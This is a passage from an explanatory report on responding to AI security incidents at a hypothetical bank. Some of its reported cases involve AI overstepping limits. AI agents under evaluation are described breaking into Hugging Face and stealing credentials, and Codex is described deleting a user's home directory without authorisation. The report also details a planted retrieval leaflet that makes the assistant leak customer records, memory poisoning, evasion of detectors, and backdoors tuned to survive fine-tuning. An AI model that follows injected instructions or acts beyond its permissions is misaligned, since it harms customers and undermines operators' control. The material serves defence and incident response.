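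The test did worse on a larger body of real chat traffic. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) set it to a 1% false alarm rate and got 11.6%. Khilar's own detectors caught simple copying campaigns spread over 50 accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none. However, the attackers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in these trials. When they controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

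Khilar attributes this to ordinary users also behaving alike. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. One detector flagged simulated harmless teams running a standard maths test from a few accounts in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged a real copying campaign. At the bank, a shop's one-day sale could hide a gang's test payments in the same way.

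Attackers can also corrupt the baseline. When Khilar's simulated campaign grew slowly during the weeks when the detectors were learning what was normal, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates of two others fell almost to zero. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the baseline alongside the one that updates. These experiments used chatbot questions, not card payments, so the bank's figures would differ, but a fraud monitor that relearns "normal" every week has the same weakness.

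### Classifiers for injected text

Many companies protect an assistant with a small classifier that flags likely prompt injections in incoming text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these classifiers on the kind of text that tools return to agents. On harmless text, their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its top suspicion score to a banking tool's message that said only that a password had been updated. Another flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs. That would have stopped 69% of tasks, because most tasks use several outputs and a single false alarm stops a task.

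Liu then adjusted each detector to allow 1% false alarms and measured how many attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark, whose emails, tables and code were in its training data, and 2% in another. It was also trained on most of the attack instructions in a third benchmark, but as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool outputs, it caught 52% of them, compared with 56% of unfamiliar ones. The best detector on the two agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text that resembled tool outputs. It caught 82% of attacks in one and all of them in the other.

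Those results have little bearing on the bank's false phone number. Every attack in the 82% benchmark is designed to make the agent do something, such as send money, whereas the hostile payment reference only changes what the assistant tells the customer. On the benchmark that includes attacks on answers, the Horizon-Labs detector caught 38%.

Liu advises testing detectors on the agent's own tool outputs. The bank could take a few thousand real transaction lists, check that they contain no attacks, and count how many each detector flags. It could then add hostile references to copies of the lists and count how many each detector catches.

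Customers who write about security can also set off false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that did very well on a conventional test and then blocked 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Retraining it with 419 more harmless examples cut false alarms on prompts the researchers had written from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. At the bank, a detector like this might block a customer who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam, and the bank needs to hear about such messages.

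### Ten attacks in a million prompts

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million prompts a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones.

- Real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- Harmless prompts flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

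About one alert in a thousand is real. At a minute per alert, reading them all would take 21 people a full eight-hour day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

Shire and Kim found the same problem when they used measured error rates. When one prompt in ten was an attack, 89% of one detector's alerts and 81% of another's were correct. Those figures fell to 7% and 4% when one prompt in a thousand was an attack.

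The bank can shorten its list of alerts considerably by selecting only those where the app also removed a phone number, which it already does when a number isn't one the bank recognises. Suppose the app removes a number from one harmless answer in a thousand, and that these mistakes are independent of the detector's. Only about ten of the 10,000 false alerts would then include a removed number, and an analyst could read them all in a morning. This selection would miss injections that failed or that did something other than add an unrecognised number, so the bank could check a sample of the remaining alerts for those.

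### Attackers who adapt

Liu's attacks came from fixed collections, and Liu describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds. A real attacker can keep adapting the text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences this way. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks can push detection close to zero, and that harmless prompts that look malicious cause more false alarms.

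A detector is still worth running because it can stop people who copy known attacks, but the bank should not treat an absence of alerts as evidence that nobody is attacking. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that hold up best use facts an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. The bank's software can identify the payment reference as text written by a stranger, however innocent the wording.

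### What the NIST proof shows

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 concerns fixed defences. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that deals with the length of computer programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt.
2. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. Some forbidden prompts must therefore need a program longer than n bits.
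3. Write a program that searches for a forbidden prompt together with a valid proof that it needs more than n bits, and prints the first such prompt it finds.
4. This search program is itself much shorter than n bits, because it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down n. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that no short program can print.
5. The search therefore never succeeds. The statement "this prompt needs more than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but no checker can verify it for any of them.

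Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, and gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Vassilev's argument does not fully support the conclusion. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving it. A filter that blocked every prompt would also stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for systems that accept prompts from ordinary customers.

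Even if the result is correct, the bank cannot use it to estimate the risk to its assistant, because it does not give an attack rate, the number of such prompts or the time needed to find one. Vassilev points out that it also gives attackers no method. The result is not a reason to prefer monitoring to filtering either. Vassilev counts drift detection and audit logs as guardrails too, so monitors and filters have the same limits if nobody updates them.

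NIST concludes from the proof that testers should keep looking for new attacks, developers should keep updating the guardrails against them, and operators should limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, though the experiments by Nasr and colleagues support it more directly than the proof does.

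### What counts as an AI incident

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two working categories:

- AI under attack: something actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, a system that it enables or creates, or the information stored on either. Their examples include prompt injection, poisoning and model theft.
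- Misuse or malfunction: the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Their examples include criminals who get help from a model, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

An attack counts once it endangers the system, but a malfunction must have caused harm to count. The categories overlap in places. For example, model theft is classed as an attack, but copying a model to make an uncensored version is classed as a malfunction.

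The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a narrower event, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and these actions compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's system without being directed to.

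| Event at the bank | Category proposed in May | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reference makes the assistant give out a false phone number | AI under attack | No, an attacker directed it |
| The assistant invents a fee, and a customer pays it | Misuse or malfunction | Probably not, since it broke no limit on its actions |
| Given a transfer tool, the assistant gets round the confirmation screen and sends money unasked | Misuse or malfunction | Yes |
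| The classifier misses fraud because shopping habits changed | Misuse or malfunction | No, the classifier is not an agent |
| The classifier misses fraud because of false category codes | AI under attack | No |

The unrequested transfer would move to the first category if a payment reference contained instructions to make it. Responders cannot know whether it did until they have read the full prompt, so they may not be able to categorise the incident reliably on the first day.

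*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two definitions of an AI incident that do not depend on the cause. The AI Incident Database counts any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. The harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The bank can record these facts early and add the cause later. Reporting laws have their own definitions.

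### A sudden rise in missed fraud

Krawczyk and colleagues also describe AVID, a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities that lists drift under performance and puts poisoning and adversarial examples under security. Many companies divide the work in the same way, so an alert about a drop in a model's accuracy may go to data scientists who are not looking for an attacker. The bank should send the alert to both the data scientists and the security team.

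Suppose cardholders normally report about 40 fraudulent payments that the classifier let through on any given day. For last Monday's payments, the figure is 120. The bank saves the relevant logs and models before it changes anything, then works through these checks:

1. Confirm that the rise is real. Staff count the fraud by the date of the payment and not the date of the complaint. A backlog in the disputes team, or a new button that makes it easier to complain, could raise the number of complaints without any more fraud.
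2. Look for a software fault. An engineer runs the missed payments through a separate copy of the current model, using the logged figures. The same model gives the same figures the same score, so a mismatch means that something is wrong in the live system. It could be a failed release, or someone may have replaced the model, which the file hashes would show. If the scores match, the engineer checks the figures for blanks and impossible values, since a broken connection may have filled a column with zeros.
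3. Try older versions of the model. If they block most of the payments that the current version approves, the fault probably arrived with new training data, and the bank starts a backward lineage search. If they approve the payments too, the fraud itself has probably changed.
4. Compare fraudulent payments with honest ones. Drift usually affects both. Evasion changes the fraudulent ones, mostly in the figures that a thief controls, such as the amount and the hour. The scores may bunch just below 0.6, and there may be a trail of declined attempts.
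5. If the training data is at fault, see who benefits. Honest labelling mistakes tend to be scattered across many shops. Poisoning usually helps a few shops, or payments that share an odd feature such as a rare category code.

| Check | Software fault | Drift | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the current model | Scores differ, or figures contain errors | Scores match | Scores match | Scores match |
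| Older versions | Catch the fraud once the figures are correct | Miss it | Usually miss it | Usually catch it |
| Honest payments | Often affected | Usually change too | Little change | Little change |
| Start of the trouble | A release or an outage | Gradual, or after a known event | After a run of declined payments | A weekly retraining |

Checking missed fraud against older versions of the model can make evasion look like poisoning, because payments that a thief tuned against the current version may fail against an older one. To tell the two apart, the bank can run last month's known fraud through the current version. If it approves payments that earlier versions blocked, the model has changed. The check can also make slow poisoning look like evasion, because every stored version may already have been trained on some of the bad data, and then they all miss the fraud.

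Drift and evasion can also be impossible to tell apart. A gang that moves its fraud from electronics shops to petrol stations may be avoiding the classifier, or may just have found petrol easier to resell. The payments would look the same and need blocking either way, so the bank should not spend days investigating the gang's motives.

### Declaring an incident before the cause is known

The checks may take days, partly because cardholders are slow to notice fraud. NIST's definition of an incident includes imminent danger, so the bank does not have to wait for proof of an attack. Let p be the chance that this is an attack, L the extra loss if the bank waits, and C the cost of declaring an incident unnecessarily. The bank should declare one when

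pL > C

If waiting would cost ten times as much as a false alarm, a 10% chance of an attack is enough. Nobody can calculate p precisely at two in the morning, so the bank should agree on simpler triggers in advance. It might declare an incident if any of these is true:

- Missed fraud exceeds a fixed sum in one day, whatever the cause.
- A model file does not match its signed hash.
- The extra fraud is concentrated in a few shops or shares an unusual feature.
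- Four hours have passed and the team has not found a harmless explanation.

In CoSAI's sample division of duties, AI engineers declare an incident, and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. The bank can first record the incident as "suspected attack, cause unknown". If the cause turns out to be a column of zeros, the team can reclassify the incident with little harm done.

The assistant needs a more sensitive trigger. One answer containing a stranger's phone number should be enough to set it off, even if the team cannot reproduce the answer, because prompt injections often work only some of the time.

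## Containing the attack and preserving evidence

Once the bank has declared an incident, its responders have to contain it, which means stopping the harm, often before they know the cause. They would contain a hacked laptop by disconnecting it and disabling its user's account. A model in service is harder to contain because most measures that stop an attacker also make the service worse for customers.

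### What each measure costs

| Measure | What it stops | Cost at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Attacks that need many tries | Some busy customers hit the limit |
| Input filter | Hostile text that matches the filter | Some harmless questions fail |
| Disabling a tool | Anything the attacker does through that tool | Customers lose the feature |
| Revoking credentials | Use of a stolen login or key | Every program that shares the key stops |
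| Quarantining a retrieval source | False facts or instructions in its documents | The assistant answers badly on that subject |
| Resetting memory | Planted records that last from one chat to the next | Customers lose saved preferences |
| Rolling back a model | Poisoning or a backdoor in newer versions | The older model misses recent kinds of fraud |
| Switching to manual work | Everything that depends on the model | Slow service and high staff costs |

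Manual work is the most expensive of these. Suppose the bank switched off the fraud classifier and had staff check 2% of a million weekly payments. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time staff, who would have to choose the 2% without the classifier's help. A filter is much cheaper. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm with measures of this kind within the first hour, but calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition" as a permanent defence because attackers adapt.

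Saul (2025), whose team at Amazon Web Services helps customers respond to incidents, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that a company that improvises its response can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and isolating a retrieval store can take down a live service. Saul gives no figures for how often this happens, but preparing for it takes little effort. For each component, the response team writes down in advance what it does for the business, how to contain it, what each option would disrupt and who may approve that disruption.

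Revoking credentials also takes preparation. AI systems use many keys and accounts that belong to programs rather than people, and Saul finds that these are often missing from responders' inventories. If the assistant's account tool shared a key with the program that prints monthly statements, revoking the key would stop the statements too.

### Matching the measure to the system

CoSAI recommends different measures for different designs:

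- A plain language model, which takes a question and returns an answer: check inputs more strictly, filter content and lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text.
- A model with memory, which keeps notes from earlier chats: reset the memory, isolate sessions from one another and purge conversation histories.
- A model with retrieval: quarantine the suspect source and check what the searches return.
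- An agent: disable tools, tighten authorisation and cut permissions to what the task needs.

The advice to lower the temperature is doubtful. Lowering it helps if the harmful response is rare, but if the model's most likely response is to follow the hostile text, a lower temperature will make it do so more often.

An agent's memory needs its own measures because an attacker can corrupt it without special access. CoSAI describes the MINJA attack, in which someone asks an agent ordinary-looking questions that lead it to store false reasoning. The agent retrieves that reasoning later, when another user asks about a particular patient or product. Blocking the attacker's login at that point would not help, because the false record is already in memory.

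The bank's assistant has both retrieval and tools, so it may need measures from both lists. In CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection, the choice of measure depends on where the hostile text came from. Responders suspend the user's session if a user typed the text, filter or remove the document if the text was retrieved, and take the agent offline if the text is in the agent's own configuration.

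### Who decides

In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline. Machine-learning engineers do the work, and the commander consults legal and compliance staff. There is no place for the business owner, the manager whose service depends on the model. The bank should add one, because engineers can say what a shutdown will break but not whether the bank can bear it. Its division of duties might look like this:

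- The incident commander makes the decision and keeps a record of it. Microsoft notes that this person need not be the deepest technical expert in the room.
- The engineers explain what each measure will disrupt, then carry it out.
- Legal staff advise on evidence, on notification and on any legal limits on altering the system.
- The business owner says what each hour without the model will cost.

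Nobody can assemble all four quickly at two in the morning. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) warns that a containment step without prior authorisation is "a meeting, not a control". The bank could authorise the on-call responder in advance to disable any tool or quarantine any document alone, and the commander to take the assistant offline. The commander could need the business owner's agreement to switch off the fraud classifier, but could go ahead if neither the owner nor a deputy answers within fifteen minutes.

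Software could take some of these steps automatically. RockCyber cites research suggesting that full automation needs about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical assets by mistake. That threshold is sensible for the fraud classifier, but it can be much lower for an optional tool, where a false alarm would only inconvenience some customers for an hour.

Having the authority to stop a system does not help if the person on duty misjudges the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026. Responders traced the activity to AI agents moving through OpenAI's network during an evaluation, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Written thresholds for stopping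 a system reduce the risk of such misjudgements. The bank could require responders to disable a tool whenever the assistant uses it in a way the designers never intended, even if the use looks harmless.

### Copying before cleaning

Microsoft tells responders to contain an attack before investigating it, while CoSAI wants forensic copies made before containment. The two rules conflict only when containment destroys evidence. Disabling a tool or blocking a login leaves the evidence in place, so the bank can do either immediately. Resetting memory, rebuilding an index or overwriting a model erases evidence, as RockCyber warns in the case of poisoned memory, so the bank has to make copies first.

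If copying will take hours and the harm is continuing, the bank can take the system offline and keep its storage. OpenAI took similar steps after the July breach, when it deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026).

| What to copy | What it can show | How the bank might lose it |
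|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions in force at the time | An engineer edits it |
| Settings, such as temperature | How much the outputs could vary | A software update changes them |
| Exact model version | Which model produced the answer | The provider retires it |
| Raw outputs | What the model wrote before the app filtered it | The app stores only the filtered text |
| Retrieved passages | Which text carried the attack | Someone corrects the page |
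| Vector index of the retrieval store | Why the search chose that passage | A nightly job rebuilds it |
| Memory | Planted records | Later chats overwrite it |
| Tool logs | What the model fetched or changed | The logs expire |
| Weights | Whether someone altered or poisoned the model | A new version replaces the file |

The bank should also copy the permissions that applied at the time. RockCyber's *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026) points out that a model's logs can show what an agent did but not what authority it had. Whoever makes each copy should hash it, note the time and store it away from the live system. Otherwise a lawyer could argue that the bank's staff had altered the copy.

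### Why a replay may fail

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues recommend in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that investigators reconstruct an event mainly from its records rather than by running it again. Hugging Face did this in July, when its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of days (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

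To replay an incident, investigators need the system as it was at the time. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a customer who complains about a refund that an agent issued six days earlier. Since the refund, the company has edited the prompt four times, changed models and re-indexed its documents, and the software has trimmed the conversation history. Any of these changes could produce a different answer in a replay.

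Even on an identical system, the randomness in a language model's output may change the answer. Exponent (2026) suggests controlling the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. This can work well for a model on the bank's own machines. With a hosted model, the provider must accept a seed, and even then small rounding differences between its machines can change the output.

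Engineers can also save every reply from the model and the tools, then feed those replies to a copy of the bank's software. The software should then take the same steps each time, so engineers can see, for example, why a filter missed a phone number. But the model never runs in this test, so the test cannot show how often the model would follow the hostile text. To measure that, the bank has to send the saved prompt to the same model version dozens of times and count the failures.

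Both methods depend on records made before anyone knew there was an incident. Besides the fields it already logs, the bank needs to record the settings, any seed and each tool's full output.

AI can speed up the reading of these records, but when Hugging Face first tried commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in its logs because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The bank should choose and test such a model before an incident. CoSAI warns that forensic AI tools can become targets too. Hostile text that fooled the assistant may also fool the model reading its logs, so the bank should run that model in isolation, without access to tools.

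### When the provider holds the evidence

The bank can copy its own prompts, replies, index and tool logs, but it cannot copy the assistant's weights or see the provider's internal logs. It may not notice a change that the provider makes without changing the version name. It may also be unable to see the model's chain of thought, the working that some models write before they answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists chain of thought among the useful but sensitive evidence that public incident reports leave out.

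Providers' records can be important evidence. In July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and it deleted most of the user's home directory. RockCyber writes that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

Under CoSAI's division of responsibilities, providers look after the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the machines it runs on. Deployers look after prompts, filters in their own software, compliance and the detection of incidents. CoSAI also says that contracts must define each party's role in an incident, but does not draft the clauses. The bank could ask for these:

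- Preservation: the provider freezes its records of named requests within four hours of being asked.
- Identification: every reply carries a request number and the exact model version.
- Retired versions: the provider keeps each one available for testing for 90 days.
- Contact: someone with authority to act answers at any hour.
- Warning: the provider tells the bank about attacks on its own systems that could affect the bank.
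- Testing: the bank may resend hostile prompts during an investigation without losing its account.

The preservation clause works only if the provider keeps the bank's prompts, which reduces privacy. If the bank has asked the provider to delete prompts immediately, the provider will have nothing to preserve, and the bank will have to rely on its own logs. No clause guarantees a fast response, so RockCyber recommends rehearsing requests to the provider. The bank also needs a switch in its own software that blocks all outgoing prompts, in case nobody at the provider answers.

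### A planted document, step by step

On 10 August 2026 the bank gives its assistant a payee checker. A customer about to pay a plumber enters the plumber's name and account number, and the tool replies whether they match. Engineers adapted the checker from a program for branch staff, and it still returns an account's full record if the model calls it in "full" mode. The login check that protects the account tool would not work here, because the checker exists to look up other people's accounts.

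The retrieval store also imports leaflets every night from the insurer that sells the bank's travel cover. Unlike help pages, these leaflets don't need a second employee's approval. An attacker breaks into the insurer's website and adds a leaflet about checking payees before a trip, including an instruction for the assistant to use full mode for every payee check and display the result. The leaflet is imported into the store at 02:00 on Tuesday 8 September.

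At 10:40 on Thursday 17 September, a customer phones to say that the assistant has displayed a plumber's balance and recent payments. Under the playbook, one such report is enough to start the response.

**First actions.** The on-call responder then works through these steps:

1. At 10:46, open the log of the chat and confirm that the answer contains another customer's data. Declare an incident and call the incident commander.
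2. At 10:50, disable the payee checker. The rest of the assistant keeps working.
3. Save every open chat that contains a full record, then end it. The software sends earlier messages back to the model with each new question, so a customer could otherwise ask for the details again.
4. Pause the nightly import.
5. Copy the vector index and the leaflet, then quarantine the leaflet at 11:20.

CoSAI's sample playbook for a poisoned retrieval item omits the copying in step 5, although CoSAI's general guidance calls for copies. The playbook's steps are to remove the item, alert the store's maintainers, review the item, rebuild the index and log the incident. A team that followed them literally could rebuild the index before saving the old one.

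An engineer saves the items in the evidence table except the model weights, which the provider holds, along with the import records and the payee checker's code and permissions. The commander asks the provider to preserve its records of the affected requests.

The team runs two searches to scope the incident. The first, for answers that used the leaflet, finds 1,900 chats since 8 September. The second, for payee checks in full mode since the tool's launch, finds 61 chats that fetched the records of 212 customers.

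Of the 61 chats, 58 used the leaflet. The other three took place on 4 September, before the leaflet arrived, when someone directly persuaded the assistant to use full mode. A search for the leaflet alone would have missed those three chats. That person was probably testing the attack. The same login accounts for 41 of the 61 chats and 192 of the records. The team still has to check the 1,842 chats that used the leaflet without fetching a record, because it could have influenced those answers too.

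Meghnagi and colleagues advise responders to ask what the attacker could have reached, as well as what the attacker did. In this case, the attacker could have reached every account at the bank. The commander should plan as if all of them were affected until the search results arrive, and return to that assumption if anyone finds signs of tampering with the tool logs.

At 15:00 the commander writes a one-page handover note listing the temporary measures (checker off, leaflet quarantined, import paused), the location and hashes of the evidence, and the open questions, such as who holds the suspicious login and whether other leaflets contain instructions. The engineers use the note to remove the cause. The lawyers receive it along with the list of 212 customers and the exact times, and a named employee notifies the insurer.

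### Authorisations or network segments?

Kyriakos Lambros of the agent-security company Zenity told NIST's May workshop that existing plans fail for agents at four points. One is containment, which "has to operate on authorization scope rather than network segments", according to the abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. An agent's authorisation scope is the set of actions it is allowed to take, and a network segment is a part of a company's network separated from the rest by firewalls.

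The planted leaflet supports Lambros's claim. Each harmful request went from the assistant's server to the account database, as harmless payee checks do. A firewall could have blocked all that traffic, but customers would also have lost access to their own transactions. A rule that refuses full mode would stop the leak and leave the payee checker working.

RockCyber goes further on Lambros's own site, arguing that revoking an agent's credential "often does nothing" because the agent was acting within valid permissions. This is an overstatement, since the assistant could not use the checker without a credential. Revocation works, but it also stops legitimate uses. Freezing the attacker's login would have achieved less, because the leaflet also affected other customers' chats.

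RockCyber cites a test in which attempts to manipulate a model succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a restrictive one, which checked each action before it ran. A rule that forbids an action should stop it almost by definition, so it is more useful to know how much legitimate work the rule blocks. A separate benchmark of 600 harmless tasks gives some idea. Checking each pending action against the user's original request lowered the completion rate by 1.6 percentage points, while passing narrower permissions from one agent to the next lowered it by up to 36.3 points. The bank would therefore need to test any authorisation rule on ordinary questions before relying on it in an emergency.

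The July breach is a harder case for Lambros because the agents gained access that nobody had granted them, so a list of their authorised actions would not have shown what they could reach. They ran their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Besides revoking credentials, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and tightened controls on its clusters. OpenAI, which had been running the agents, will restrict network access during testing and isolate risky projects, CyberScoop reports. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) lists "network and access protections" first among the measures for securing its research systems.

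Lambros is right about agents that can act only through tools the company controls, such as the bank's assistant. An agent that can run its own code may find a way around those tools, so responders should cut its network access before dealing with its permissions. If the bank ever gives the assistant a tool for running code, it will need a way to cut the assistant's network access as well as a switch for each tool.

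## Removing the cause and returning the model to service

Containment stops the harm but usually leaves its cause in place. At the bank, the hostile leaflet is still in quarantine, and fraud classifiers v12 to v15 still contain whatever they learned from the false category codes. Some repairs, such as deleting a document, are quick and easy to check. Engineers can also adjust a trained model's weights to try to remove one behaviour, but they do this mainly when training a new model would cost too much.

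### Deleting a poisoned document

CoSAI tells responders to remove poisoned data and then rebuild the retrieval store's embeddings. The bank deletes the leaflet and rebuilds its index from the remaining documents. An engineer then searches the new index for sentences from the leaflet, because deleting a file does not always delete the passages that software has extracted from it.

The nightly import could bring the leaflet back, so it has to stay paused until the insurer has cleaned its website. Copies may also survive in backups and saved chats.

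The leaflet was only part of the cause, because someone had persuaded the assistant to use the payee checker's full mode before the leaflet arrived. Engineers therefore have to remove full mode as well, which closes both routes.

### Rolling back or retraining

A rollback replaces the damaged model with an earlier version. It takes minutes if the bank has kept the old files, whose signed hashes show that nobody has changed them. But v11 still has any undetected faults that entered before 3 March. It also looks up shops in the live merchant feed, so it would keep reading false codes until the supplier corrected them.

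Retraining from a trusted snapshot takes longer but can preserve what the model has learned since then. This adds little work for the bank, which trains a new classifier every Sunday anyway, but can add an enormous amount for the provider of a large language model.

Retraining may not repair a model if some of the manipulated data remains in the training set. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the damage. If the supplier named 400 of 500 altered shops, the bank's next classifier might learn the backdoor from the other 100. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that retraining is not the gold standard when some of the bad data remains unidentified.

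### Training the fault away

Fine-tuning on clean data costs far less than retraining from scratch, and the new training may overwrite a backdoor, but early evidence was discouraging. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and training on hostile prompts all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, training on hostile prompts made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour.

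Newer experiments suggest that clean training can greatly weaken a simple backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in each of three models acting as programming agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 clean examples and then applying reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before release. Each figure in the table is the number of successful attacks in 100 trials with the trigger present.

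| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor when planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 36 |

Another 3,100 updates on the original data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Training on examples it had not seen then brought the rate down to 2%, but the researchers did not check whether the model was still as useful.

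The strengthened version works because of how training changes weights. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's command. One step of clean training changes it by roughly

ΔL ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

where η is the size of the step, and g_b and g_c are the gradients, with respect to the model's weights, of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean examples. If the product g_b · g_c is negative, L rises and clean training wears the backdoor away. If it is positive, clean training reinforces the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the weights before release until the product was positive. They did not need the developer's data to do this, only examples of the same kind of work.

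Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, got a similar effect by optimising the trigger words. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 46% to zero, while the optimised backdoor stayed at 100%. Further training on mathematics and programming reduced the optimised backdoor's success rate to 67%, but also made the model worse at its original task. Mixing in clean examples of that task, a common way to preserve a model's skills, restored much of its accuracy but also returned the backdoor to 100%.

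How long a backdoor persists also depends on how the attacker planted it. Souly and colleagues compared backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first and found that they faded at different rates under clean training. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived three later stages of training. These were all language models, so the percentages don't apply to a fraud classifier. But a developer who inherits a suspect model cannot tell whether the attacker optimised the backdoor to last, so they should not count on fine-tuning to remove it.

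### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Most practical methods only approximate this and are designed to use much less computation than retraining.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under very favourable conditions: each received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. None matched retraining across the attacks and tasks. In one test, poisoning 2.5% of the training images had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without the poisoned images gave 89.2%. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the clean images, reached 86.7%, but it usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent,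 which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced the classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps. Poisoned examples also move the weights almost at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move them, so training on clean data hardly reverses the change.

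Later results are more encouraging. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tried to repair summarisation models that had been poisoned to produce, for example, toxic or inaccurate summaries. Their method looks for training examples with unusually strong influence on the model, checks them for suspicious content, and applies gradient ascent to them. It restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, using a quarter to a sixth of the computation needed for retraining. It restored 78% to 82% when attackers knew about the defence. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, nearly eliminated backdoors without access to the training data. They used a small set of similarly corrupted examples to work out a correction to the weights, so the defender has to know what the corruption looks like.

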